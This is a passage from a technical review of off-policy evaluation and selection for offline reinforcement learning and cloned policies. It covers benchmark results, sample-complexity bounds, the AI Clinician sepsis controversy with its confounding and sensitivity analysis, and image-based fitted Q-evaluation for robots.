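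A few failures are not enough either. If 5% of 1,000 demonstrations fail, and failures match the target policy as often as successes do, the expected number of matching failures in the 50-step example is about a quarter of one run. Off-policy estimation therefore needs a different kind of log from the one that is best for cloning, with failures and a variety of behaviour. (RoboFQE, a version of FQE for camera-driven robots, comes up in a later section.)

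### Simulated control with rewards in the log

Cloned policies were fairly easy to rank when the log was suitable. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) trained 256 policies on each of ten simulated tasks, which ranged from swinging up a pole to steering a humanoid using its own camera. On each task, 64 of the policies were behaviour-cloned, using eight combinations of network size, depth and learning rate, each at eight training lengths. Another 128 came from CRR, an algorithm that imitates the log but favours actions with high predicted value. The last 64 came from D4PG, which maximises predicted value without a constraint keeping it near the logged behaviour. They ran every policy 100 times to measure its true return.

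For the cloned and CRR policies, the rank correlation between FQE's estimates and true return was above 0.9 on most tasks. The best of the five top-ranked policies was often almost as good as the best in the whole set. FQE did much worse for D4PG on the humanoid tasks. On those tasks, the value function that D4PG learned during training gave D4PG's policies the highest estimates of any, although they were actually the worst.

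Nearly all the estimates based on value functions from training were too high, but the overestimates were smallest for the clones. This makes sense, because a clone seldom chooses an action that is missing from the log, so *Q* rarely has to extrapolate. The result for clones is the best from any method that needs no rollouts, but the conditions were favourable because the logs had rewards and the candidates varied widely. One learning rate was a hundred times the other, and some networks were far smaller than others. Paine and colleagues did not investigate how much data reliable selection requires.

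Fu and colleagues compared more estimators in their two-part benchmark, DOPE. In the easier part, the logs came from reinforcement-learning agents that were still learning, so they include both good and bad behaviour. The candidates, some of them behaviour-cloned, trained on those same logs. In the harder part, the logs came from many sources, such as human operators and random movement, and most of the candidates had learned separately by trial and error. The benchmark's best-known figures are rank correlations of 0.69 in the easier part and 0.25 in the harder one.

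The results by task show how unstable the estimators are even in the easier part:

| Estimator | Median rank correlation, nine tasks | Worst task | Best task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted per-step importance sampling | −0.17 | −0.72 | 0.91 |
| Density ratio (DICE) | −0.11 | −0.58 | 0.44 |
| Doubly robust | 0.55 | −0.47 | 0.88 |
| FQE, predicting a distribution of returns | 0.69 | −0.23 | 0.94 |
| FQE, minimising squared error | 0.70 | −0.48 | 0.96 |
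| Rollouts in a learned model | 0.90 | −0.33 | 0.98 |

Every estimator ranked the policies backwards on at least one task. For both versions of FQE, that task was inserting a peg with a simulated arm. Importance sampling was nearly useless overall but among the best on the humanoid, where squared-error FQE had a correlation of about zero. When FQE failed, it tended to greatly overestimate poor policies, which is the worst kind of error for someone who will run the top-ranked policy.

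The order changed in the harder part, where importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator ranked policies better than squared-error FQE, though FQE still had the lowest regret for its top choice. Without rollouts, an evaluator cannot tell in advance which pattern a new task will follow. Fu and colleagues do not report results for the cloned policies separately, so the benchmark can't confirm the high correlations that Paine and colleagues found for clones.

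### Why choosing can be as hard as estimating

Ranking policies is usually easier than estimating their returns, but Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) proved in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that selection needs essentially as much data as estimation in the worst case.

If an evaluator can estimate every candidate's return to within ε/2, the candidate with the highest estimate has a return within ε of the best candidate's. Selection therefore never needs much more data than estimation does.

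For the other half, suppose somebody had a selection method that needed very little data. They could turn it into an estimator as follows.

1. Take the policy whose return is to be estimated, and add a choice before the task begins: accept a fixed payment *r* and stop, or go on and play.
2. Create two candidates. One always accepts the payment, so its return is exactly *r*. The other always plays, so its return is the unknown one.
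3. Add the new opening step to the log. The evaluator invented it and knows its outcome, so this requires no new data.
4. Run the selection method. If it picks the payment, the unknown return is at most about *r*. If it picks playing, the return is at least about *r*.
5. Change *r* to the middle of the remaining range and repeat.

If the unknown success rate is 62%, the method chooses playing over a payment of 0.5, then chooses a payment of 0.75 over playing, and then a payment of 0.625 over playing. Each choice halves the range of possible success rates, so seven choices narrow it to less than one percentage point. A selection method that needed little data could therefore be turned into an estimator that needed little data, and for some problems no such estimator exists.

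The proof of that last point, in the 2023 version of the paper, uses a corridor-like task. At every step, only the action the behaviour policy takes least often leads onward, and all the others lead to a dead end. The only reward is at the far end. With *A* actions and *H* steps, at most one recorded run in *A*^*H* reaches the reward, which is fewer than one in a million for two actions and 20 steps. Any method that reliably picks a policy within ε of the best needs a number of runs that grows at least as fast as *A*^(*H*−1)/ε², apart from logarithmic factors.

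Even so, selection can still work in some cases. If all the candidates are equally good, any choice is correct, however hard it is to estimate their return. Demonstrators also don't systematically avoid the right action. In the 50-step example, each extra step multiplies the data needed by 1/0.9 rather than by *A*, although the total still grows exponentially with the length of the task.

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues set out what different methods must assume to do better:

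| Method | What the log must cover | What the candidates must include |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Every action the candidates would take | No requirement |
| FQE | The situations and actions of every candidate | No requirement |
| Selection by Bellman error | The same, and those of an optimal policy | A value function close to the optimal one |

A log can cover every action and still be subject to the exponential bound, as the corridor example shows. FQE requires stronger coverage, in which no candidate reaches any combination of situation and action more than *C* times as often as the log does. In the corridor, *C* is over a million. When *C* is modest and the network can represent the values, a reasonable amount of data is enough for FQE.

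*C* plays the same role here as in Spencer and colleagues' bound on how badly a clone can do. For the 50-step policy, *C* is about 1.1 if runs return to course after each deviation and 194 if they never do. It is infinite for a clone that drifts somewhere the demonstrator never went, so FQE's guarantee fails for the clones whose mistakes an evaluator most needs to detect.

*Bellman error* measures how far a value function is from satisfying the Bellman equation. Methods based on it choose among value functions, each with its own policy. Behaviour cloning produces no value function, so these methods don't apply directly to clones. They can also mislead when value functions are available. For example, multiplying the optimal value function by 100 leaves its policy optimal but makes its Bellman error huge.

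### Ninety Atari policies

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues also tested FQE on two Atari games, Seaquest and Breakout, with a widely used dataset of recorded play. They trained 90 policies by conservative Q-learning, an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm, varying the length of training and how strongly the algorithm penalized optimistic value estimates. They then estimated each policy's return from five different samples of the dataset and compared the estimates with its real score.

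The Kendall rank correlations were 0.12 for Seaquest and 0.02 for Breakout. This measure is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so FQE ordered about 56% of pairs correctly in Seaquest and 51% in Breakout, compared with 50% for guessing. The figures appear to pool all five samples, so some of the misordering may come from estimates being higher overall in one sample than in another.

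Selection did similarly poorly in a separate test. Each sample had a million recorded steps from different stages of an agent's learning, half for training the candidate policies and half for choosing among them. Picking at random gave an average regret of 40 to 70% of the gap between the best and worst policies. Neither FQE nor a method based on Bellman error reliably did better than random, and FQE's choices varied widely between samples.

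In four small control tasks, by contrast, the researchers made sure that the log covered every candidate, and FQE usually picked a good policy. Shortlisting ten policies with FQE and then choosing among them by Bellman error worked better than using either method alone. On Atari, the combination was no more reliable than either method alone.

The Atari policies learned from rewards instead of cloning the recorded play, and they could depart from it, so they were probably harder to evaluate than the cloned policies of Paine and colleagues. Still, the test shows that a standard estimator can be useless even with a million steps of varied play and a reward at every step.

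### Tuning the estimator

FQE trains a neural network, so someone has to choose the network's size, its learning rate and the length of training. In DOPE, the two versions of FQE had nearly the same median, but on the humanoid task one had a rank correlation of 0.74 and the other −0.02. Paine and colleagues used default settings throughout and left open how to choose them.

This leads to a regress, because an evaluator who uses FQE to choose among policies then needs another method to choose among versions of FQE. *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* (2022) says there is no reason to expect the second choice to be easier than the first. *Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2020) argues that cross-validation, the standard way to tune a model, is impossible here because measuring an estimator's error is itself off-policy evaluation.

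Cief and colleagues dispute this. Their method splits the log at random, applies a candidate estimator to one part, and computes an unbiased estimate on the other, using importance sampling or the doubly robust formula. It then records the squared difference between the two estimates. After ten splits, it adds a margin for uncertainty to each candidate's average squared difference and chooses the candidate with the lowest total. The unbiased estimate is noisy, but so are the labels in ordinary cross-validation, and averaging reduces the noise in both cases.

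They tested it on nine classification data sets, treating each guess at a label as an action with a reward of 1 if correct. When the method chose both the estimator and its settings, its squared error was about a tenth that of an earlier selection method. These are all one-step problems, and Cief and colleagues leave longer ones to future work. In the 50-step example, half of the 1,000 demonstrations would contain only two or three matching runs, too few to check an estimate against.

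For longer tasks, one can check how well *Q* satisfies its own equation on held-out steps. The *temporal-difference error* at one step is *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *r* − γ*Q*(*s*′, π(*s*′)), and one possible score is the average of its square. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, explain that this score is biased whenever chance affects what happens next.

Suppose an arm closes on a ball and is equally likely to grip it firmly or loosely. A firm grip always leads to success, with a reward of 1, and a loose grip always leads to failure. With γ = 1 and a log in which the two outcomes are equally common, an incorrect value function gets the better score:

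| | Correct values | Incorrect values |
|---|---|---|
| Before the grasp | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Firm grip | 1 | 0.75 |
| Loose grip | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mean squared temporal-difference error | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Tournament score | 0 | 0.0625 |

The correct function predicts 0.5 before the grasp and 1 or 0 afterwards, so squaring the difference penalises it for chance that no function could predict. The incorrect function's predictions are less extreme, which makes the jump smaller.

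The last row is the remedy that Liu, Zhao and colleagues propose, LSTD-Tournament. It averages the errors before taking their size, so that good and bad luck cancel. To stop real mistakes from cancelling as well, it first multiplies the errors by the values of each candidate function *Q*_*k* in turn, and keeps the largest result:

score of *Q*_*i* = max over *k* of ∣average of *Q*_*k*(*s*, *a*) · (*Q*_*i*(*s*, *a*) − *r* − γ*Q*_*i*(*s*′, π(*s*′)))∣.

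The evaluator chooses the function with the lowest score. Nothing in the basic formula needs tuning.

In tests with a simulated hopping robot, the candidates were value functions from 15 versions of the simulator with different gravity, or 15 with different amounts of random disturbance. One version served as the real world. The tournament was the most reliable method. Others sometimes did better but failed badly when a different version served as the real world. BVFT, an earlier method that *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used successfully to tune FQE, mostly gave the same results as the squared error.

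The tournament's guarantee assumes that one of the candidate functions is correct. It also weakens when two candidates are nearly identical, as often happens when they differ only in a setting such as the learning rate. Van der Laan and colleagues address both problems by multiplying the errors by the *differences* between candidate functions and subtracting a penalty to allow for every candidate being somewhat wrong. Their method was often more accurate on the hopping robot and about equally accurate on DOPE.

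Such checks are still necessary when the held-out loss is low. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) used a learned model of the environment to estimate the success rates of language-model agents, and found no consistent correlation between the model's held-out losses and the accuracy of its estimates. One agent had an estimated success rate of 50.8% but an actual rate of 16.5%.

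Better tuning also cannot make up for a log that lacks the right data. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues replaced data from the target policy with data from a very different policy, most of the selection methods they tested became less accurate.

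## Sepsis treatment: when no trial policy may be run

Doctors cannot check an estimate by running the policy on patients, as researchers could in the games and simulated control tasks. Much of the medical research concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give fluids through a vein and, if blood pressure stays low, *vasopressors*, drugs that raise it. *Artificial intelligence in health care* puts hospital mortality above 40% for septic shock, the form in which fluids alone cannot maintain blood pressure, and notes that doctors still disagree about how to balance the two treatments.

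Intensive-care records suit off-policy estimators in that they include deaths as well as recoveries. Researchers usually divide each stay into four-hour steps. The patient's measurements are the observation, the doses of fluid and vasopressor are the action, and survival is the reward.

Most candidate policies here come from reinforcement learning, which tries to improve on the doctors instead of copying them. Imitation learning produces the *cloned clinician policy*, a model that predicts which treatment a doctor would give. This model can be a candidate itself, and it also serves as the behaviour policy for importance sampling. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes how imitation stays close to the records but ignores outcomes, while maximising estimated survival drifts towards treatments that cannot be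 verified from the records.

### Ranking 96 policies on simulated patients

Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing treatment policies much as other machine-learning researchers choose models. Their method splits the records in two, trains candidates with different settings on one part, estimates each candidate's return on the other, and keeps the candidate with the highest estimate.

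Comparing the estimators required knowing the policies' true returns, so the study used a simulator. Each simulated patient has four vital signs and may have diabetes. A policy can switch antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation on or off, and the return is +1 for survival and −1 for death. A policy that chose treatments at random generated 10,000 patient histories for training and 10,000 for validation. The 96 candidate policies were all trained by reinforcement learning and differed in network size, learning rate and length of training.

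| Estimator | Rank correlation with true return | Models to fit | Setting to choose in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) | 0.89 | A series of networks for every candidate | Number of refits |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 | One model of the behaviour policy | Amount of softening |
| Learned patient model | 0.66 | One model of how patients change, and one of rewards | Length of simulated stay |
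| Weighted doubly robust, using FQE | 0.64 | Those for FQE and importance sampling | Both of theirs |

*Softening* makes a deterministic policy take a different action with a small probability ε, so one mismatch with the record no longer reduces a patient's weight to zero. The doubly robust estimator combines the two best methods but ranked policies worse than either. Its top choice sometimes had a regret above 0.5, or roughly 25 percentage points of survival. Every method's five top-ranked policies usually included the best candidate or one nearly as good.

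FQE takes a lot of computation. With 20 refits for each of 96 candidates, it fits 1,920 networks, while importance sampling fits one model and reuses it. Tang and Wiens therefore suggest using importance sampling to narrow the 96 candidates to 24, then ranking those with FQE. This needs a quarter of the network fits, and the regret was about the same as with FQE alone or slightly lower. The combined method did worse than FQE alone only with very small validation sets of around 500 patients, perhaps because importance sampling was then too noisy to discard the right candidates.

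Choosing a policy is harder with real patient records than in this simulation. Random treatment covers every action, whereas doctors avoid most of them. Regret rose slightly when a near-optimal policy generated the validation data. Some candidates had only one round of training, which made them easy to reject. The estimators also had data on everything that affected a simulated patient's survival. The experiment supports the two-stage shortcut, but a hospital should not expect a correlation of 0.89 with its own records.

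### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt on real records is the AI Clinician, described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018). Komorowski and colleagues trained it on 80% of 17,083 admissions to a Boston hospital. They grouped the patients' four-hour summaries into 750 states and the doses into 25 combinations. They counted how often each treatment led from one state to another, and computed the policy with the highest expected return. The return was +100 for a patient who survived 90 days and −100 for one who died.

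Repeating the grouping 500 times gave 500 candidates. The researchers used weighted importance sampling to estimate each candidate's return on the remaining 20% of admissions, and kept the one with the highest 95% lower confidence bound. On 79,073 admissions elsewhere, the chosen policy had a median estimated return of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Patients who received doses close to the recommended ones had the lowest mortality. Imperial College London said in a press article, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, that the system matched or beat the doctors' decision 98% of the time.

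These returns look less plausible when converted into mortality rates. The calculation discounts rewards by 1% per step, so a patient who survives a typical stay of 14 steps contributes about 88. A return of 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 18%, close to the 16.4% in the test records. A return of 84.5 corresponds to about 2%, or possibly as much as 8% if the estimate rests on unusually short stays. Either the policy would prevent most sepsis deaths, or the estimate is too high.

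### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Five months before the AI Clinician appeared, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), who included three of the AI Clinician's five authors, showed in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* how such an estimate could go wrong. They trained a similar policy on the same Boston database and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of these patients had received the recommended treatment at every step, and their stays averaged 3.7 steps instead of the usual 13.

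The result for imitation was not much better. The deterministic policy closest to a clone always gives the doctors' most common treatment, and it matched 167 patients, with stays of six steps. A clone that varied its treatments as the doctors did would allow the calculation to include every patient, but its estimate would be the doctors' own average outcome.

The few patients whose treatment matched the policy are also unrepresentative. For a policy of never treating anyone, the formula keeps only patients who received neither drug, and they were less ill to begin with. As a result, never treating appeared to be the best policy in one of the comparisons by Gottesman and colleagues.

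Komorowski and colleagues softened their policy so that it chose its recommended treatment 99% of the time. This gives every patient some weight, but each time a patient's treatment differed from the recommendation, that weight is still divided by about 2,400, other things being equal. Patients whose treatment matched throughout can still dominate the estimate.

Lower mortality among patients whose doses matched a policy's recommendations is also weak evidence that the policy is good. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses, and found that mortality was lowest where the gap was zero. They found nearly the same curve for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated. The sickest patients receive the largest doses, so the patients whose doses are furthest from almost any modest recommendation are also the most likely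 to die.

### Estimating what the doctors would have done

The cloned clinician policy is itself hard to estimate. It has 18,750 probabilities, one for each combination of 750 states and 25 treatments. The AI Clinician's training set has nearly 200,000 steps, which is about ten per combination on average and fewer for unusual doses.

Grouping patients into states introduces its own error. When Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 states from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed on the treatment only 26% of the time. Komorowski and colleagues kept their chosen policy fixed and re-estimated the doctors' policy with 500 different groupings. The chosen policy's lower confidence bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in 66.4% of the groupings. In the rest, a medically meaningless change in the grouping removed this clear advantage.

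Another problem is that the database dates a laboratory result from when the nurse took the sample, so a patient's recorded state can include results that the doctor had not yet seen. A clone trained on these states learns to predict the doctor's choice from results that played no part in it.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in most of the original paper's 500 models, a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the doctors. They argued that the evaluation lets a policy avoid being judged on the hard cases. If a patient dies despite aggressive treatment, the death lowers the doctors' score but barely affects the score of a policy that would have treated the patient differently. In their re-creation, the learned policy recommended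 no treatment for one patient through hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the no-treatment estimate reflects only the healthiest patients. They said this effect could not explain their own policy's score, because their policy gives vasopressors more often than the doctors did. They also objected that the re-creation used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs, and that one patient proves little. They had limited the policy to treatments that doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment.

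The re-creation cannot show what the AI Clinician would have recommended, so the objection to it is fair. The rest of the reply is less convincing. Giving more vasopressors rules out only one kind of favourable selection among patients. Treatments that are common at each step can also make up a very rare course of treatment. If doctors followed the recommendation half the time at each of 14 steps, about one patient in 16,000 would match throughout.

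The two sides also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted the policy to get credit for restoring blood pressure, which vasopressors do almost at once. Komorowski and colleagues cited trials in which improving such short-term measures led to worse survival, which is a good reason to judge a treatment by survival. But survival is a single yes-or-no outcome for a whole stay, so it doesn't show which dose helped.

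Summarizing the record in four-hour steps also hides the order of events within each step. If a patient's blood pressure falls and then recovers after the doctor gives a vasopressor, all within one step, the summary can show a patient with normal pressure receiving the drug for no apparent reason. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse and said the system was nowhere near ready for use on patients.

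### A harmful drug that looks helpful

More records would not remove *hidden confounding*, which occurs when doctors act on something that affects survival but is missing from the data. For example, a doctor may notice that a patient looks grey and confused but never write it down.

Suppose a drug raises mortality by five percentage points in every patient, and doctors give it mostly to those who look less ill:

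| How ill the patient looks | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly | 800 | 120 (15%) | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| Severely | 200 | 90 (45%) | 800 | 320 (40%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 210 (21%) | 1,000 | 340 (34%) |

If the record omits how ill the patients looked, only the bottom row is visible, and the drug seems to cut mortality from 34% to 21%. Importance sampling gives the same wrong result. Half of the patients received the drug, so every treated patient gets a weight of 2, and the estimated mortality for treating everyone is 21%. If the record included how ill the patients looked, a treated patient would get a weight of 1.25 if mildly ill and 5 if severely ill. The estimate would then be 30%, which is correct and higher than the 25% mortality for treating nobody.

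Doctors usually give more treatment to sicker patients, which makes helpful treatments look harmful. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive care and many had died, so the algorithm selected an option that almost none of them had received.

Cloning does not avoid the problem. Suppose another drug lowers mortality from 40% to 30% in the severely ill but raises it from 10% to 15% in the mildly ill, and doctors give it only to the severely ill. With equal numbers of each, 20% of their patients die. A clone without data on severity gives the drug to a random half of each group, and about 24% die. Importance sampling would still put the clone's mortality at 20%, because it would use the same clone as its estimate of the behaviour policy. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement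 Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) sets out conditions under which cloning can still match the expert, but checking them requires a causal diagram, which the records alone do not supply.

The effect also appears in simulation, where a policy's true performance can be measured. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag using their sepsis simulator, which Tang and Wiens later adapted. Oberst and Sontag hid each patient's glucose level and diabetes status while a policy was learning. Importance sampling and a learned patient model both overestimated the policy's performance, and it did poorly when run in the simulator.

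### How much hidden knowledge would it take?

Evaluators cannot tell from the data what was left out, so they use *sensitivity analysis* to find how strong a hidden influence would have to be to overturn a result. They set a limit on that influence and compute the range of returns compatible with it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting the estimate if the range is narrow and collecting more data if it is wide.

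One common limit, Λ, is the largest factor by which the doctor's private knowledge could have changed the odds of treatment. For the harmful drug above, the recorded odds are even, so a treated patient's true weight must lie between 1 + 1/Λ and 1 + Λ, and the weights must add up to 2,000 patients. Giving the deaths the smallest and largest weights allowed produces these ranges:

| Limit Λ | Mortality if all are treated | Mortality if none are treated |
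|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing hidden) | 21% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 18–26% | 28–43% |
| 2 | 16–32% | 26–51% |
| 4 | 13–51% | 21–59% |
| No limit | 11–61% | 17–67% |

An evaluator who assumed a limit of 1.5 would still confidently choose the harmful drug. The true value in this example is 4, because the doctors treated mildly ill patients at odds of four to one. At that limit, the ranges contain the right answers but no longer show which policy is better. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) develops bounds for sequences of decisions without assuming such a limit, and notes that bounds with so few assumptions can be conservative.

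The ranges widen quickly when there are many decisions. A factor of 1.5 at each of 14 steps can compound to a factor of almost 300. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports the same pattern for a closely related limit in demonstrations on sepsis care and autism treatment. When hidden information affected one decision, the analysis could still compare policies with a limit above 5. When it affected every decision, the analysis became uninformative at a limit near 1.5.

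Sensitivity analysis can also guide the choice of policy. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) hides the diabetes variable in the sepsis simulator and picks the policy with the best worst-case return. The economics survey describes a similar method that shifted the recommended treatment from fluids towards vasopressors on the Boston records. According to the survey, this shift agrees with earlier clinical meta-analyses.

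Randomised trials offer less support for vasopressors. The systematic review *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* reports that starting them early in all patients did not improve survival in two adequately large trials. It attributes the conflicting results of observational studies mainly to confounding by severity and differing definitions. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) also reports that earlier use of one such drug, vasopressin, does not lower mortality. These findings do not test the AI Clinician, which adjusts doses to the patient, but they weaken the case for trusting a policy on the grounds that it favours vasopressors.

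### Recommendations in front of doctors

Expert review can reveal weaknesses that an average return does not show. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a system that finds similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest predicted mortality. Weighted importance sampling on 6,928 patients estimated the system's return at 2.97 points above the doctors' overall, but 2.98 points below among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. That shortfall could be due to chance, but the system did significantly worse on these patients than on the rest.

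They then gave 228 critical-care physicians written descriptions of complex cases, and a panel of five sepsis experts rated every possible treatment. Unaided physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. Physicians who saw the system's single recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, although always following it would have achieved 31.8%. They often improved on a poor recommendation by choosing a treatment close to it. The improvement over unaided physicians was not statistically significant, and the ratings are expert opinion, not patient outcomes. Still, an estimate of how a policy would perform on its own is evidently a poor guide to how doctors will perform with its advice.

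Tests on current patients have moved slowly. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of a trial registration, describes how the AI Clinician team first showed batches of patient data to off-duty doctors, then planned to run the system at the bedside in four British intensive-care units. The entry, dated February 2023, describes an observational study of 64 participants due to finish that June, and lists its status as unknown. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, report that few such systems have reached clinicians in a study that measured their effect on care.

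Hospitals do run trials of treatment rules, but they compare rules that doctors already consider acceptable. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a trial that randomly assigns hospitals to a lower or higher threshold for adding vasopressin and compares deaths within 28 days. A trial like this can compare two policies but not 500, so researchers would still have to use recorded data to rule out nearly all of the candidates.

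## Camera-driven robots: estimating success from logged trials

Unlike a hospital's log, a robot's log can contain everything that influenced the recorded choices. If a trained policy controlled the arm, the log can hold every image the policy received, whereas a person steering the arm by remote control may see things that the cameras miss. But fitting a model to images is harder than fitting one to a table of measurements, and a trial usually has only one label, success or failure, at the end. Recent versions of fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) handle both difficulties fairly well if the log includes failed trials.

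### Telling usable actions from hopeless ones

An early method ranked policies without estimating their success rates. Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, call an action *feasible* if a perfect policy could still complete the task after it, and *catastrophic* if no policy could. Knocking the ball off the table is catastrophic, while a clumsy grasp that leaves the ball within reach is not. Let ε be a policy's average chance per step of making its first catastrophic choice, and *c* the largest chance that bad luck ruins a feasible one. Over *T* steps, the policy's success rate is then at least

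1 − *T*(ε + *c*).

With 20 steps, ε = 1% and no bad luck, that is 80%. The loss grows with *T*, rather than with *T*² as in Ross and Bagnell's bound, because a failed attempt counts only once, no matter how early it goes wrong.

The log does not show which actions were catastrophic. Every action in a successful trial must have been feasible, but a failed trial may contain a catastrophic action or just bad luck. Irpan and colleagues get around this by assuming that the task itself is feasible, so that a perfect policy would always succeed from the start. Under that assumption, they can score a candidate's value function *Q* by comparing its average on successful trials with its average on all trials:

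SoftOPC = average *Q*(*s*, *a*) over successful trials − average *Q*(*s*, *a*) over all trials.

If a share *p* of the trials succeeded, the score equals (1 − *p*) times the gap between the average *Q* for successes and the average for failures. In a log without failures, the score is zero for every candidate. A second version, OPC, replaces *Q* with 1 if it exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

Irpan and colleagues tested both scores on 15 models that picked objects out of a bin using a camera over the robot's shoulder. The models' real success rates ranged from 17% to 91%. On a log of 4,000 real grasps, 40% of them successful, SoftOPC had a rank correlation of 0.94 with real success, and OPC had one of 0.87. Choosing by SoftOPC gives a selection regret of about 2 points. The wide range of quality made the ranking easier, but the scores listed in the paper still give a correlation of 0.84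 among the six models that succeeded more than 80% of the time.

The log can consist almost entirely of failures. In a simulated version, a nearly random policy collected a log with 1% successes, and SoftOPC still reached 0.94, probably because random behaviour covers many situations. The larger obstacle is that the method needs a value function whose highest-valued action is the policy's choice, and a behaviour-cloned policy has no such function.

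### Fitting values to camera images

*RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) applies FQE to camera images. It fits a value function for each candidate, so the candidate can be any policy that outputs actions. The only reward is each trial's label, 1 for success or 0 for failure, which is the target for the last step. If nobody recorded the outcome, a vision-language model labels the trial by comparing the final image with the task instruction. The labelling happens once, and all candidates share the labels. At every earlier step, the target depends on the action the candidate would take at the next logged image, as in ordinary FQE. The final estimate averages the fitted values over the logged starting images.

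The robot never moves during this process, and using the evaluator does not require knowing how likely the people or policies in the log were to act as they did. The network receives the instruction, along with image features from DINOv3, a vision model pretrained on other images.

Sampling the candidate's own next action is essential. Suppose an earlier policy carried a ball to the basket but let go too soon half the time. If the targets used the recorded next actions, carrying the ball would be worth 0.5 for every candidate. With sampled actions, it is worth about 1 for a candidate that waits to let go and 0 for one that always lets go early. *ALOE* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses similar value functions to train robots, makes the same point that values fitted to recorded outcomes describe the mixture of people and old policies in the log.

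### Results in simulation and on a real arm

Deng and colleagues first used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten manipulation tasks each. For each task, the log held 50 human demonstrations and 25 rollouts of partly trained behaviour-cloned policies. The candidate policies were also behaviour-cloned. The errors below are percentages of the true return.

| Suite | Step limit | True success rate | Error | Error with demonstrations only | Error from assuming no failures | Correlation with success rate |
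|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 220 | 84% | 3.4% | 19% | 19% | 0.96 |
| Object | 280 | 80% | 4.6% | 29% | 25% | 0.90 |
| Goal | 300 | 77% | 2.3% | 23% | 30% | 0.90 |
| Long | 520 | 43% | 5.6% | 31% | 133% | 0.89 |

Three learned world models generate predicted video of the rollout. The best of them had errors of about 8% on the first three suites and 54% on the last.

RoboFQE's small errors are errors in estimating return, which in these tests is discounted by 1% per step and so depends heavily on speed as well as success rate. They do not mean that RoboFQE estimated the success rate this closely. On the Long suite, the true return is 0.029, which corresponds to a 43% success rate at about 270 steps per success. A policy that succeeded 53% of the time but took 20 more steps per success would have the same return.

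The Pearson correlations in the last column come from only four checkpoints per suite, all from one training run and chosen to have clearly different success rates. Ranking them by training length alone might have worked well. RoboFQE also made some sizeable ranking errors. Its average misranked gap (MMRV) was 0.10 to 0.15 against success rate, the same as if it had swapped two checkpoints whose success rates differed by 20 to 30 percentage points.

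In CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, a policy must complete five tasks in a row. The candidate was X-VLA, a vision-language-action model, and the log already contained failures. RoboFQE estimated that X-VLA would complete the first task 95% of the time and all five 54% of the time; the true rates were 96% and 76%. Deng and colleagues say the gap grows because the log has fewer examples of the situations in which later tasks begin.

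The real-robot test is closer to the problem of choosing a policy. The log held 150 demonstrations of stacking coloured blocks with a low-cost arm and 100 rollouts of a behaviour-cloned policy. None of the three candidate policies had contributed to the log. In 100 trials per task, SmolVLA succeeded 58.5% of the time, π0.5 81% and another behaviour-cloned policy 33%. RoboFQE's average error was 7.5%, compared with 10 to 25% for the world models, and its correlation with success was 0.90. Its MMRV was 0.11, so it still put some policies in the wrong order.

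That accuracy is surprising because the vision-language model labelled only 83% of the real trials correctly. If it mislabelled successes and failures at the same rate, a policy with an 81% success rate would appear to succeed 71% of the time, and one with a 33% success rate would appear to succeed 39% of the time. The average error for the three candidates would be about 12%, so either other errors must have partly offset the wrong labels, or the labelling mistakes were mostly of one kind. Equal mislabelling rates would shrink the differences between policies without changing their order, so they would affect a ranking less than an estimate.

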